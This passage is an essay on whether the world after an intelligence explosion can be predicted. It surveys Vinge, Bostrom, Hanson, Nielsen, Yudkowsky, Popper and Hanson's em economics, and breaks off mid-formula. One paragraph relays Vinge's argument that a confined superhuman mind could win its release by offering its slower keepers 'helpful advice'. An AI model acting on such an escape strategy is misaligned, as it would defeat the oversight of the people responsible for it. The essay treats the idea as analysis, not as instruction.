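# Whether the World After a Technological Singularity Can Be Predicted

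## What it would mean to predict a world after an intelligence explosion

A technological singularity is the transition that smarter-than-human minds would bring about if anyone built them. In the literature, it usually happens through an intelligence explosion, a feedback process in which intelligent machines design still more intelligent machines. The usual result is superintelligence, a mind or system of minds far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Many writers also claim that people living before this transition cannot foresee the world after it. That claim is separate from whether or when the transition will happen. The dispute over it is partly about machines and economies, but a good deal of it is about what counts as a prediction. Writers who seem to contradict each other sometimes have different kinds of forecast in mind.

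### Where the idea comes from

The term "singularity" is older than the claim that the world after an intelligence explosion can't be predicted. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam published his memory of a conversation with John von Neumann about the accelerating pace of technology, which seemed to be approaching an "essential singularity" beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue. The remark is not about machines smarter than people. Strictly, it is not about prediction either, since familiar life could end even if people could foresee what would replace it. Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, quotes the passage and takes von Neumann to have had ordinary progress in mind.

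In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He also forecast that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

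Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, combined the two strands. In *Talk for USENIX'05*, Vinge (2005) traces his advocacy of the idea to an opinion piece in the January 1983 issue of *Omni*. He gave a fuller statement ten years later at a symposium co-sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center, where he described the creation of greater-than-human intelligence as a point where "our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

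Vinge chose the word "singularity" by analogy with mathematics and physics. In his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, he described a mathematical singularity as a place where some regularity property is lost, though nothing need become infinite there. The graph of the absolute value of *x*, for example, has a finite height at zero but no single slope. Someone who had seen only the falling left-hand side would expect the curve to keep falling past zero, but it rises. Vinge also took from physics the suggestion that what comes after a technological singularity is intrinsically less predictable than earlier technological advances were.

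"Completely unknowable", Vinge's phrase in a 1995 interview with *Wired*, is an absolute claim, unlike the comparison "less predictable than earlier advances", and much of the later dispute concerns this difference. It came into the open in 1998, when the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Hanson explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that conversations on the subject ranged so widely that nobody examined any one point for long. Thirteen people commented, though Good, who was invited, did not. Vinge responded, and for two weeks in September anyone could join the argument on an email list.

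In his responses, Vinge reduced his position to two claims: that superhuman intelligence looks plausible if technical progress continues for a few more years, and that it would yield forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". Hanson, in *Singularity – Clarifying Timing Claims* (1998), was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable". That reading is a little generous, because Vinge wrote in the same responses that his intuition still supported the strong version, even as he came to find a level-headed view of superhuman minds more plausible.

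### Three theses under one word

The philosopher Nick Bostrom used his comment, which a later anthology reprints beside those of Brin and other participants, to take the word apart. Bostrom found three distinct ideas in it and named them:

- Verticality: a point in time at which technological development becomes extremely fast.
- Superintelligence: the creation of superhuman artificial intelligence.
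- Unpredictability: a point in time beyond which people can predict nothing, except maybe what they can deduce directly from physics.

Vinge seemed to believe Verticality, Superintelligence and Unpredictability together. Bostrom was not at all sure that Unpredictability would hold even if the other two were true. The definitions support his doubt, since neither speed nor intelligence entails that nobody can foresee the result. Gunpowder burns too fast for anyone to follow, but a chemist can still list the products beforehand. And if an observer knows what a mind wants, the broad outcome may be easier to predict when the mind is very good at getting it than when it is clumsy.

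The claim that the later world is unpredictable is also much stronger than it looks, because it requires that knowledge of that world be impossible to get, not just missing. Bostrom pointed out that anyone convinced of this would have no reason to try to make the singularity happen in a desirable way, because they could not anticipate how any present action would affect the world after it. This consequence is unwelcome, which doesn't make the thesis false, but anyone who holds the thesis in full must accept it, and Vinge did not. He wrote that if the transition came slowly, speculating about what superhumans might be like would be a matter of life and death.

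Very rapid change does make prediction harder. In a July 1998 post, Hanson pointed out that prediction gets harder as the gap between the forecast and its target date widens, whatever the two dates are. The claim that prediction fails past some special moment is much stronger, but the two are easy to confuse when change speeds up. If the transition packed a century's worth of change into one year, a forecast made a year ahead would fare about as badly as a century-ahead forecast does now, and on a calendar this would look like a point past which prediction fails. Hanson objected to Vinge on similar grounds. Most people will grant that our descendants may become very hard to envision over a billion years, but Vinge expected the same within a few years of the first superhuman machines.

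Writers still differ on whether unpredictability belongs in the definition of a technological singularity. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* includes it as one element of the term, but also argues that people can reasonably expect the changes to be profound, which is itself a prediction. Bostrom thought it a purely verbal question whether a foreseeable transition would deserve the name "singularity", but he regretted the habit of including unpredictability in the definition because it creates a mental block. It seems better to leave it out, so that "technological singularity" names an event and how far anyone can foresee its results remains an open question.

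### When is something predictable?

Michael Nielsen, a physicist who took part in the same discussion, interpreted "unknowable" in practice as "unpredictable" and observed that predictions are seldom certain. Sunrise is nearly certain, but most of what people forecast is not. On his account, we can predict something when we have reason to think some possible futures are more probable than others. His example was the American presidential election between Bill Clinton and Bob Dole. Nobody could be certain beforehand that Clinton would win, but the available information justified giving him a very high probability.

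By that standard, a single sound reason to think one outcome more likely than another is enough to refute total unpredictability, and Nielsen thought physics and computer science already provide several. His examples weaken Bostrom's version of the thesis less than they seem to, because that version exempts whatever people can deduce from physics. The unresolved disagreement is over institutions, economies and behavior, and Nielsen was much less sure about those. He conceded that the physical constraints were arguably not so interesting, and that people had learned in the twentieth century how hard it is to forecast social and political institutions even within our existing society.

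He also noted that only part of life might become unpredictable. He argued that Vinge's conclusion requires a "Dominant AI", one that takes control of every area where people regard their own dominance as important, but very intelligent machines might want something else. Humans and bacteria could each be called the dominant species on Earth, depending on how one defines dominance, and they live largely in different niches. If superintelligent machines settled into a niche that people hardly use, the areas they left alone would stay about as predictable as they are now. Whether we can predict the world after the transition may therefore depend on whether we are asking about the price of land or the aims of the machines.

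In an email debate (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), Hal Finney suggested that we might draw some simple conclusions about how superhuman minds will behave without coming close to understanding their thoughts. He took up the familiar comparison of humans facing such minds to insects facing humans. Insects grasp nothing of human society, but a butterfly keeps away from large animals, including people. Since some people do try to catch butterflies, this instinct amounts to a crude model of human behaviour that is detailed enough for the butterfly's needs. One weakness of the comparison, which Finney did not dwell on, is that natural selection had a very long time to fit the butterfly's instinct to large animals, while humans would meet superintelligence without any such preparation.

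### Five kinds of forecast

People who say that the later world is unpredictable often mean that nobody can name a single value for some quantity in it. Hanson made a point forecast of this kind in the email debate. He assumed that total computing power drives growth and keeps growing at its present rate even when it dominates the economy, and he concluded that the world economy would double about every two years. A point forecast is the easiest kind to check and the easiest to get wrong, since a doubling time of fourteen months would refute this one.

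A probability distribution spreads a bet across several outcomes. Someone might give 20% to a doubling time under one year, 50% to one between one and five years, and 30% to anything longer (the figures are invented). Vinge did part of this in September 1998 when he ranked scenarios from most to least probable, without attaching numbers. The most probable was a very hard takeoff, meaning an abrupt transition, that would start in networks of many small processors. The next was a future in which engineers never learn to manage complex software and no singularity happens. He called such betting foolish, but a ranking is enough to pass Nielsen's test.

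An exclusion is a prediction that something will not happen, and it leaves everything else open. Exclusions are attractive because they hold whatever goals the machines have. Nielsen's examples are of this kind. There are good reasons to think that no machine will ever send a faster-than-light signal, which would permit messages to the past. If quantum mechanics is right, no machine will copy an unknown quantum state either. Two groups of researchers noticed this in 1982, using only facts that physicists had known since the 1920s, which suggests that present theory may imply other exclusions that nobody has noticed. Another example, from computer science, is the Succinct Circuit Value problem, which is to find the output of a huge logic circuit from a compressed description of it. There is a proof that no classical algorithm that works without randomness can solve it efficiently in every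 case. Most specialists expect that quantum computers can't either, but nobody has proved this, although Nielsen wrote that the proof covers them.

A conditional forecast states what follows if some assumption holds. Sandberg (2009) reviewed models of the singularity, from conceptual sketches to detailed growth models, and concluded that extremely rapid growth becomes likely if mental capital can be copied, as it could be with artificial intelligence or brain emulation. Such a forecast can be useful even when nobody knows how probable its assumption is. But we can use it to predict the actual future only to the extent that we can judge how likely the assumption is, and if the assumption fails, the forecast can't be tested. Hanson's two-year doubling time is also conditional, so the kinds of forecast overlap.

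The last kind of prediction gives the overall structure of an outcome without its detail. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to start a wave of colonisation that would spread through space as a sphere at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. This gives the shape and rough speed of the expansion, but not what the colonists would build. He wrote that even if we knew which value would come to govern the later world, we might be unable to work out what physical arrangement would maximise it, or to grasp intuitively what living there would be like. Vinge also made structural forecasts in the same essay where he told readers to discard their models. He expected that a world of superhuman minds would still have plenty of niches for automation of about human ability.

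### What a bad forecast costs

Any reason to depart from equal probabilities satisfies Nielsen's test, even a bad one, which can make a forecast worse than equal probabilities would. The logarithmic score measures how much worse. A forecaster who gave probability *p* to the outcome that happened receives a penalty of −log₂ *p* bits. The penalty is zero for full confidence in the right outcome and rises by one bit each time *p* halves. Forecasters minimise their expected penalty by stating the probabilities they really hold.

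Suppose that the political order after the transition can take one of five forms, and that a forecaster with no evidence gives each of them 20%. This is an ignorance prior, a set of probabilities assigned before any specific evidence comes in, and it costs log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, whichever form turns up. (Whether five equal shares are the right way to express ignorance is a harder matter.) Forecast skill is then the improvement on that baseline:

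| Probability given to the actual outcome | Cost in bits | Skill against equal probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.32 | +2.00 |
| 50% | 1.00 | +1.32 |
| 20% | 2.32 | 0 |
| 5% | 4.32 | −2.00 |

A forecaster who gave the actual outcome 50% loses 1 bit and has shown skill, while one who gave it 5% loses 4.32 bits and would have done better to admit ignorance by giving all five outcomes equal probability. Compared with that baseline, a forecaster who puts 80% on a favourite and 5% on each of the other four gains 2 bits when the favourite happens and loses 2 when it doesn't, and so must be right more than half the time to do better. A forecaster who puts 50% on the favourite and 12.5% on each of the others needs to be right only about 34% of the time.

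Ruling out one of the five forms and spreading the probability equally over the other four reduces the forecaster's penalty slightly, from 2.32 bits to 2, if one of those four occurs. But if the forecaster gave the excluded form a probability of zero and it occurs anyway, the penalty is infinite. This is a good reason to assign a small probability even to outcomes that look impossible.

The arithmetic makes Vinge's advice about old models precise. After a structural break, a change in the process that generates the data, old regularities may fail. An economist whose model fits past data well may keep producing confident forecasts after such a break, and a confident wrong model is worse than admitted ignorance. That doesn't mean everyone should assign equal probabilities, because someone who always gives each of five outcomes 20% loses exactly 2.32 bits every time, however much evidence comes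 in.

There are four competing views on how much forecasters can predict. The first, held by Vinge and those who follow him, is that nobody can foresee what happens after superhuman intelligence emerges. The second is that present economics and social science still apply. The third is that goals and competition narrow the outcomes, and the fourth is that this is ordinary unpredictability, like that of weather and share prices. The disagreement is about whether economic models still work when machines replace labour, how well people forecast earlier great changes, what probabilities to assign when little is known, and whether deliberate action can make the outcome more predictable.

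## The view that nothing beyond superhuman intelligence can be foreseen

Vinge compares people with goldfish. He liked to imagine bringing Mark Twain into the twenty-first century by time machine. Twain could not have forecast most of what he found there, but somebody could explain it to him within a day or two, while nobody could explain it to a goldfish. On Vinge's account, earlier inventions often had consequences that surprised people but that they could understand afterward, and this would stop being true once minds greater than human exist. The comparison is about understanding, so it does not by itself show what people can foresee.

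### Vinge's argument

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, argued mostly by analogy with animals. Together with his later interviews, the essay yields roughly this argument:

1. After the transition, minds greater than human drive progress and decide what the world is like.
2. Those minds stand to us as we stand to goldfish.
3. A goldfish cannot understand the human world, even with an explanation.
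4. So people cannot understand the world that those minds make.
5. Nobody can foresee what they cannot understand.
6. So nobody can foresee that world.

To support the idea that greater minds would drive progress, Vinge gave a short history of problem-solving. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection works, because each trial has to happen in the real world. People can ask "what if" in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought machines that ran such simulations even faster would open a gap as wide as the one between people and other animals.

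This history is better evidence for a difference in speed than for a difference in understanding, and Vinge knew that speed was not enough. He called a human-like mind on faster hardware "weak superhumanity" and reserved "strong superhumanity" for something more. He suggested that a dog's mind could run at very high speed for a thousand years of dog time without producing one human insight. The goldfish comparison depends on strong superhumanity, which Vinge admitted is hard to describe precisely, so he offered only an analogy for the step in his argument that most needed justification.

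Damien Sullivan, another of the 1998 commentators, denied that any comparable gap separates us from greater minds. Computer scientists call a machine universal if, given enough time and memory, it can carry out any computation that any other machine can. Sullivan thought that people, or many of them, can work as universal machines. If so, a greater mind would differ from ours in speed and memory, as a Pentium chip differs from the older 8086, rather than as a computer differs from a wristwatch. He concluded that all undamaged humans and other sentient beings can comprehend the same things, but added that if he was wrong, he might never know.

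Universality is a weaker guarantee than it seems, because it sets no limit on how long understanding takes. A person working through one elementary operation a second would need about 32 million years to trace one second of a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. A July 1998 email from the same debate makes a similar point with the example of an 8086 trying to crack encryption keys that a much newer chip changes every day. By the time the 8086 found a key, the key would be out of date, and understanding that arrives too late is of very little use to a forecaster.

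Sullivan's reply works better if people can understand how a greater mind operates in general without tracing every step, and Hanson based his own answer to Vinge on that possibility. According to *Incomprehensible Minds*, also from July 1998, a defender of the goldfish comparison would have to reply that minds like ours cannot grasp the important concepts for analysing greater minds at all, not just that greater minds are very hard to work out. Nobody in the debate gave an example of such a concept, but the claim, if true, would make giving one impossible.

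Finney disputed the inference that we can't predict superhuman intelligence if we can't understand it. He noted that insects probably understand nothing, so their failure to understand people proves little. An insect does have a built-in model of its surroundings, and he thought the fair test was whether that model predicts people in the model's own terms. By this test Finney's butterfly does reasonably well, and lice, fleas and cockroaches have flourished among people without any idea of what people are doing. Bostrom made a similar point using goldfish. He wrote that posthuman life might in one sense be as incomprehensible to us as our lives are to goldfish, but that we might still usefully predict much of what posthumans do.

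Finney's examples are all insects that survived. The Rocky Mountain locust had instincts as good as a cockroach's, but it died out within about thirty years of its largest recorded swarms, probably because settlers ploughed up the valleys where it bred. A locust's model of the world doesn't include ploughs. So a crude model can correctly predict every aspect of greater minds that it represents and still miss the one that matters most to the creature relying on it. This doesn't show that nobody can foresee anything, but it does show why "we can predict some aspects of their behaviour" is only limited reassurance.

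Bostrom pointed out that if nothing beyond superhuman intelligence could be foreseen, nobody would have a reason to steer the transition, yet Vinge's 1993 essay discusses steering it. Vinge compared the people who start the transition to people who set off an avalanche. They have some freedom to choose initial conditions that make the result less hostile, even if the right nudge is hard to identify. He also argued that nobody could safely confine a superhuman machine. In his analogy, a prisoner locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly could, within a few years of the prisoner's own time, come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set the prisoner free. This is a forecast of what a superhuman mind would do, and it depends on assuming that the mind wants to get out.

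### Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

A shorter argument for unpredictability, which doesn't rely on animals, appears on LessWrong, a site where people discuss reasoning and AI. It is in the entry on the "event horizon thesis", the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's name for Vinge's position. The argument is that if you could always predict what a superintelligence would do, you would be a superintelligence yourself, since you could work out the same choices and act on them; you aren't one, so you can't always predict it.

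In chess, for example, a weak player can't predict every move a grandmaster will make, because anyone who could would be able to make those moves and play at grandmaster strength. But as Yudkowsky pointed out in his 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence*, an observer who has no idea what Garry Kasparov will play next can still be confident that Kasparov will win.

The logarithmic score can measure how much harder it is to predict a stronger chess player's moves than to predict that the player will win. Under the Elo system, which chess federations use to rate players, a player rated 800 points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10⁻²), or about 0.99 of a point per game. Ignoring draws, a forecaster who gives the stronger player a 99% chance of winning loses about 0.015 bits when that player wins. If the same forecaster could narrow each of the winner's 40 moves to four equally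 likely candidates, which would be impressive, the loss would still be 2 bits per move, or 80 bits for the game.

To predict the outcome of a chess game from the players' relative strength, a forecaster must know what the stronger player is trying to do. In a tournament, the rules and the prize money make this clear. But a grandmaster teaching a nervous child may want to lose, in which case the stronger the teacher, the more certain the child is to win. The forecaster must be able to tell which final positions would satisfy the stronger player, but doesn't need to know finer details of the goal, such as whether Kasparov prefers an elegant win to a dull one. The forecaster must also know that the opponent isn't equally strong.

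The chess example applies only partly to a superintelligence, because no rulebook fixes a superintelligence's goals. The LessWrong entry therefore claims only that anyone who can tell in advance which goals a superintelligence will have can expect it to reach them, but can't say how. How far anyone can know those goals is a separate dispute. The chess example still shows that greater intelligence doesn't in itself make outcomes harder to foresee, and that it makes them easier to foresee when the goal is known.

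Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, stated the argument more formally in *Unpredictability of AI* (2020). He defined unpredictability as our inability to predict precisely and consistently which specific actions an intelligent system will take to reach its objectives, even if we know its final goals. He argued by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as intelligent as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

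The proof is valid if matching a system's decisions amounts to matching its intelligence. That is doubtful when the predictor has outside help. Someone with a copy of the program can predict its output by running it, or by working through it with pencil and paper given enough time, without being especially intelligent. This objection doesn't refute Vinge's position, because people living before the singularity have no copy to run.

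The larger limit is that Yampolskiy's conclusion denies only that a person can predict every decision a superintelligence makes. It implies that some decisions will be unpredictable, but not which ones or how many. A beginner who sees a grandmaster's queen captured can usually predict the recapture. Yampolskiy's definition also takes the goals as known and concerns specific actions, so his result is compatible with a confident forecast of who wins, and he accepted that statistical prediction better than chance remains possible. Nielsen's standard requires only a reason to favour some futures over others, and by that standard Yampolskiy has not shown that a superintelligence is unpredictable.

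### Popper on knowledge that nobody has yet

The philosopher Karl Popper reached a related conclusion without referring to superhuman minds. He was arguing against historicism, the doctrine that social scientists can discover laws of historical development and use them to prophesy. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued that the growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history, and that nobody can predict by rational or scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow. He concluded that nobody can predict the future course of history.

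The argument depends mainly on the claim that we cannot predict future knowledge. Anyone who had predicted the full content of general relativity in 1900 would have discovered the theory that year. More generally, if we could predict today what we will only learn tomorrow, we would already know it. Popper believed he could prove this for any scientific predictor, human or machine, by showing that it cannot calculate its own future results in advance, because it finishes the calculation only after the event.

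If Popper's argument is right, it applies strongly to an intelligence explosion, in which new knowledge produces machines that produce more new knowledge. A superintelligence would be unable to predict its own later discoveries too, so there would be a limit to what it could foresee. In the 1998 email debate, Michael Lorrey similarly suggested that a singularity is always in the future, because people who grow more intelligent as they approach it can also see further ahead.

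But Popper's argument is not enough to support Vinge's view. It held just as well in 1900, when nobody was building a superhuman mind, so it can't explain why foresight should fail at one particular transition. It shows only that forecasts get worse in proportion to how much new knowledge matters. Popper himself said that it rules out predicting historical developments only to the extent that the growth of knowledge influences them, and that economists can still test their theories with conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen under stated conditions.

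Forecasters can also often predict that somebody will discover a new technique, and what it will achieve, long before anybody knows the technique itself. Gordon Moore forecast in 1965 that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling. He slowed the predicted rate in 1975, and the revised forecast held for decades, though he could not have described most of the manufacturing methods that made the doubling possible. Such forecasts work best when people have long experience of the trend, and nobody has that experience of the world after the transition.

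### Whether any familiar assumption survives

In his own 1998 comment, Yudkowsky, then a teenager, made a more sweeping claim than Popper's. He argued that when people imagine a changed world, they change one thing and fill in the rest with default assumptions, based on what they have observed to be normal. What is normal, he wrote, ultimately results from evolution, the physics of large-scale objects or game theory as it applies to mortals, none of which would survive a singularity.

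He gave a reason in each case. Intelligent design sometimes falls short of evolution, he argued, but superintelligent design would not, and the machines would undo whatever evolution had imposed. Large-scale physics, he wrote, is computationally wasteful. A basketball in flight uses an astronomical number of particles to compute one simple integral, and a superintelligence would replace it with a simulated ball and have a great deal of computing power left over. On game theory, he mostly asked whether there would still be conflicting goals, limited resources, or even more than one agent. He answered the question of what life would be like afterwards with "Mu", a Zen reply that rejects the question.

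Yudkowsky's best point is his rule that anyone arguing about life after the transition must be able to program the argument into an AI that starts as a blank slate. Applying the rule exposes many hidden assumptions about psychology. Someone who expects a superintelligence to resent its makers, or to be bored by them, has usually assumed without noticing that it would react as a human would.

The rest of the argument is uneven, despite its confident tone. A machine that replaces a basketball with a simulation still runs on matter, and Yudkowsky claimed only that familiar objects would stop being a guide, not that the underlying laws would fail. His questions about game theory have possible answers. Game theory still applies if several agents compete for limited resources, and the theory of individual choice applies if there is only one agent. Damien Broderick, an Australian writer who contributed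 to the same set of comments, thought that the only lessons of history that still held might be the rules of game theory and the laws of physics, which are close to what Yudkowsky had ruled out. Yudkowsky himself forecast in his comment that the Earth and the Sun would end up as computing elements.

Nielsen gave the fullest defence of physics as a guide to prediction. He described what he called the Defeatist Hypothesis, which holds that new technology will make possible anything the laws of physics allow, so prediction is pointless. He replied that even if technology does make all of that possible, we don't yet know what the laws allow, and finding out is a research programme. Its early results include the findings that signals can't travel faster than light and that unknown quantum states can't be copied, and the proof that no algorithm can classify all topological spaces.

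Computational complexity extends the programme to what machines can do in a reasonable time. Nielsen cited the Succinct Circuit Value problem, in which a description *n* bits long can specify a circuit with about 2ⁿ gates, so 100 bits can describe a circuit with more than 10³⁰ gates. The proof that no deterministic method can solve the problem efficiently applies only to the hardest cases, for which the running time grows faster than any fixed power of *n*. A superintelligence may never need to solve one of these cases, or may find approximate answers good enough for its purposes.

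*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) asks how far a superintelligence could itself see ahead, and uses a simple chaotic equation to find out. Start at *x* = 0.5, and at each second square the current value and subtract 1.9. Two runs that begin one ten-billionth of a metre apart agree for more than 40 seconds and then have nothing to do with each other. In a chaotic system a small error ε grows by a roughly constant factor *k* at each step, so the time until it reaches some tolerable limit Δ is

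*T* ≈ log(Δ/ε) / log *k*.

The forecast horizon grows only logarithmically with measurement accuracy. In this example, a millionfold improvement in measurement extends the horizon from 49 seconds to just 74, which implies that *k* is about 1.7 and that each tenfold gain in accuracy adds about four seconds. Measurement down to the Planck length, below which the paper assumes measurement is impossible, would extend the horizon to only about 3.1 times its starting length.

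This makes it fairly safe to conclude that no mind will forecast a strongly chaotic system far ahead from measurements alone. If superintelligent machines can't foresee the details of their own world, people living before the singularity certainly can't. But a crude measurement is enough to establish that the value in the example always stays between −2 and 2, and better instruments add almost nothing to that prediction.

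The paper also concludes that superintelligent machines may be only marginally more capable than people. That doesn't follow, because a mind that can correct its course as it goes doesn't need a long forecast, and a small advantage in foresight can produce a large advantage in a contest. The paper's chess experiment compared the moves of a chess program, Stockfish, in 100 mid-game positions with the three best moves found by a much deeper search. Increasing the number of positions the program examined 128-fold, from 2²³ to 2³⁰, didn't make it measurably more likely to find one of those moves. Yet the paper also estimates that a player who finds a better move only 5% of the time, and never a worse one, would win 60–70% of games.

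Even together, such limits give little basis for predicting how anyone will live. Nielsen added that understanding a system doesn't imply being able to predict it.

### What Vinge conceded in 1998

Vinge noticed in his replies that the commentators of 1998 mostly accepted that someone could build a machine equal to a human mind, but doubted that superhumans would be unknowable. In earlier conversations, people had mostly doubted that anyone could build such a machine.

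He conceded several points. He had once suggested that any goal a human can state and objectively check might be attainable after the transition, but he agreed that Nielsen had found clear goals that are not. He told Sullivan that he didn't expect superhumans to discover first causes or to compute with infinite numbers. He also said that he had no "killer argument" against the claim that a human-level mind can understand higher minds in at least a general way. He had only points that gave him the opposite intuition, and several of them relied on the assumption that superhuman minds would resemble distributed computer systems.

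He also described a superhuman that people could imagine fairly well. Most of what goes on in a human mind is not conscious, and the self-aware part is probably small. A superhuman might have a self-aware part no deeper than a person's and a far more capable unconscious beneath it. From outside, it would seem like a human being with extraordinarily good intuition. If superhumans are like this, the goldfish comparison is wrong about the part of them that makes decisions, though people still couldn't follow how the intuitions arose.

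In a message that Hanson forwarded to the email list on 19 September 1998, Vinge agreed that somebody who became greater than human would see a horizon and not a singularity, but he questioned the word's implication that the same person arrives on the far side. He compared the change to a four-cell embryo becoming a child. One could call the child an enhanced embryo, but the change is so large that the description seems wrong. He also pointed to the distributed systems of the time, in which processes were constantly starting, merging and dissolving. If such processes had human intelligence or more, he expected strange things to happen to the notion of a persistent self.

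He had written a scenario along these lines in 1996 and appended it to his replies as one possible "flavor of unknowability". It describes a worldwide network of billions of nodes, many of them superhuman. Large minds form to work on a hard problem, then break up into smaller ones, perhaps of human size, for other tasks. He modeled this on business corporations and on bacteria, which exchange genes across a very wide range of types. Competition in such a world need not kill the losers, because their knowledge survives. The scenario is an odd illustration of unknowability, since it is quite easy to follow. But it shows how a forecast could fail by assuming that the future world would contain separate, lasting individuals, as nearly every forecast about politics or property does.

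Vinge called the milder wording, that progress would be "qualitatively less understandable" than before, still very credible. It is also hard to dispute, and Hanson complained in the email debate that Vinge now seemed to mean only that big changes will come when superhumans do. But Vinge did not settle on the milder wording. When Jayme Lynn Blaschke interviewed him shortly after he had retired from teaching, he returned to the older version, that the world afterwards is "intrinsically unknowable" to people living before the singularity. In a 2008 interview that the technologist David Orban published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, he still placed himself nearer to the event-horizon view than most people, and he still used the goldfish comparison.

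The strong version of this view, that nothing can be foreseen, is wrong. Physical and computational limits hold whatever the machines' goals, an outcome can become more predictable as a mind with a known goal becomes more capable, and Vinge himself kept making forecasts. But people cannot, in general, predict a superintelligence's particular choices or the content of discoveries that nobody has made, and they may be unable to list the possible outcomes. The July 1998 email about the 8086 describes Vinge's worry as this last one, that we can't imagine the possibilities at all, whereas ordinary forecasters just don't know which possibility will come true. A forecaster who divides the political future into five forms can add a sixth, "none of these", and give it some probability. If the sixth comes true, the forecaster will score respectably despite having known nothing about the world that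 arrived.

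## The view that present economics and social science still apply

Robin Hanson accepted in his 1998 comment that new kinds of mind would make the future harder to see, but he saw "no sharp horizon", only vision that fades into "a fog of possibilities, as usual". On this view, the world after a technological singularity should be studied like any other distant place or period, by asking the relevant experts and applying their theories. Hanson took this approach in a 2016 book.

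### Understanding a mind without matching it

Vinge's goldfish comparison ranks minds on a scale, where no creature can understand those far above it. Like Sullivan, Hanson thought the real divide is between general systems and much more restricted ones. A goldfish can't understand people because it seems incapable of any abstract comprehension. People already have that ability, so the gap between them and a cleverer mind would not be of the same kind.

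How well one mind can grasp the general nature of another then depends mainly on whether it can think abstractly and how much it knows about minds. It doesn't have to be as intelligent as the other mind. Hanson pointed out that people had learned a lot about quantum computers after only a few years of serious thought. He added that groups of people already understand things that no single member does, so humanity can understand more than any one person can.

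Hanson acknowledged that the best understanding of the most competitive new minds might require concepts that nobody has developed yet. He saw little reason to think that people couldn't develop such concepts, or follow an explanation of them. But a forecaster needs the concepts beforehand, so his argument supports the claim that people could understand the world after a singularity more strongly than the claim that they can predict it now.

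### Whether bankers and artists know anything relevant

Hanson defended the stronger claim on an email list in July 1998. Eugene Leitl, another member, had agreed that forecasts about 2098 made in 1998 would on average be no more accurate than those made in 1898. Hanson asked him to imagine an ancestor in 1898 assigning probabilities to facts about their descendants in 2098, such as their number, weight, lifespan and majority religion. Hanson argued that a rational person in 1998 who would assign different probabilities has learned something and should forecast better.

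Hanson thought his claim held even if the later forecaster was less certain. The ancestor would probably have been nearly certain that a descendant would weigh between 40 and 100 kilograms. Someone who had heard of minds running on computers would give some probability to bodies of a few grams, or to no body at all, and would score far better than the ancestor if either happened. If the descendants turn out to be ordinary people, the ancestor scores slightly better. So Hanson's claim holds only on average, and only for forecasters who handle new information well.

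Three days later Hanson applied the point to expertise. He wrote that knowledge doesn't come labelled with the years in which it applies, and that the best experts in banking already know things that bear on banking after a singularity. He said the same of art. He saw no date beyond which people know nothing, because they knew more about 2098 in 1998 than in 1898 and would know still more ten years later.

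Leitl replied to Hanson the next day that there may be no banking or art after the singularity, which would make knowledge of either worthless. He thought an ecologist who studies food webs would be a better guide, though still a totally unreliable one. He also considered such forecasts dangerous because they give planners the illusion that they can prepare sensibly. A few old predictions came true, but people at the time couldn't tell which ones would.

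Leitl's remark about ecologists undermines part of his case, because if food webs are a better guide than banking, some present knowledge applies to the later world. His point about picking out the right forecasts in advance is harder to answer. Whether knowledge of banking still applies depends largely on how many agents there are. A bank that borrows for short periods and lends for long ones is exposed to a run, and an economist who understands why can say something about any society where some agents save and others borrow, whatever they are made of. If a single agent owns everything, there is nobody to lend to, and a banking expert has no special knowledge of whether that will happen.

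### One new technology and a lot of standard theory

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson assumes a single new technology, brain emulation. Engineers scan a particular human brain in fine detail and run a computer model that reproduces its pattern of signals. The result, which Hanson calls an "em", has the habits and skills of the person scanned, but people can copy it like a file and run it faster or slower than a human brain. He supposes that ems are cheap, then goes topic by topic, applying what experts in each field mostly agree on and fitting the results into one consistent scenario. Where he needs a number, he chooses the most likely value or one that keeps the analysis simple. He usually assumes competitive markets with little regulation.

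The book's forecasts depend heavily on two further assumptions. One is that brains remain so poorly understood that nobody can redesign an em beyond a limited set of tweaks. The other is that other kinds of artificial intelligence are less than halfway to human ability when ems arrive. The investor Peter McCluskey, who reviewed the book on his blog Bayesian Investor (2016), thought its most uncertain assumptions were those about intelligence remaining hard to understand.

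These assumptions keep ems recognisably human, so Hanson can use evidence about human workers, cities and marriages. They also mean that he answers only part of Vinge's case. An em running at a thousand times human speed is what Vinge called weak superhumanity, and Vinge accepted that people might understand a future in which human-like minds merely ran faster.

### What copying does to wages

Hanson's main economic result follows from supply and demand. Suppose one em's work is worth 50 a year to an employer, and the hardware, energy and cooling to run it cost 1 (the figures are invented).

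1. Anyone who makes another copy gains 49 a year, so people make more copies.
2. Each additional worker adds less than the one before, because employers fill the most valuable positions first.
3. Copying stays profitable until one more copy adds barely more than it costs to run.
4. The copies are interchangeable, so no employer will pay one of them more than another would accept. Everyone's wage falls to what the last copy adds, which is close to 1.

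This process is very slow with human workers, because raising and training a new worker takes about twenty years. Malthus described a similar mechanism for populations that grow until they reach the limits of their food supply.

Hanson gave a fuller version in an interview with Gizmodo. In symbols, the wage for a type of job is about

*w* = *h* + *T*/*n* + *m*,

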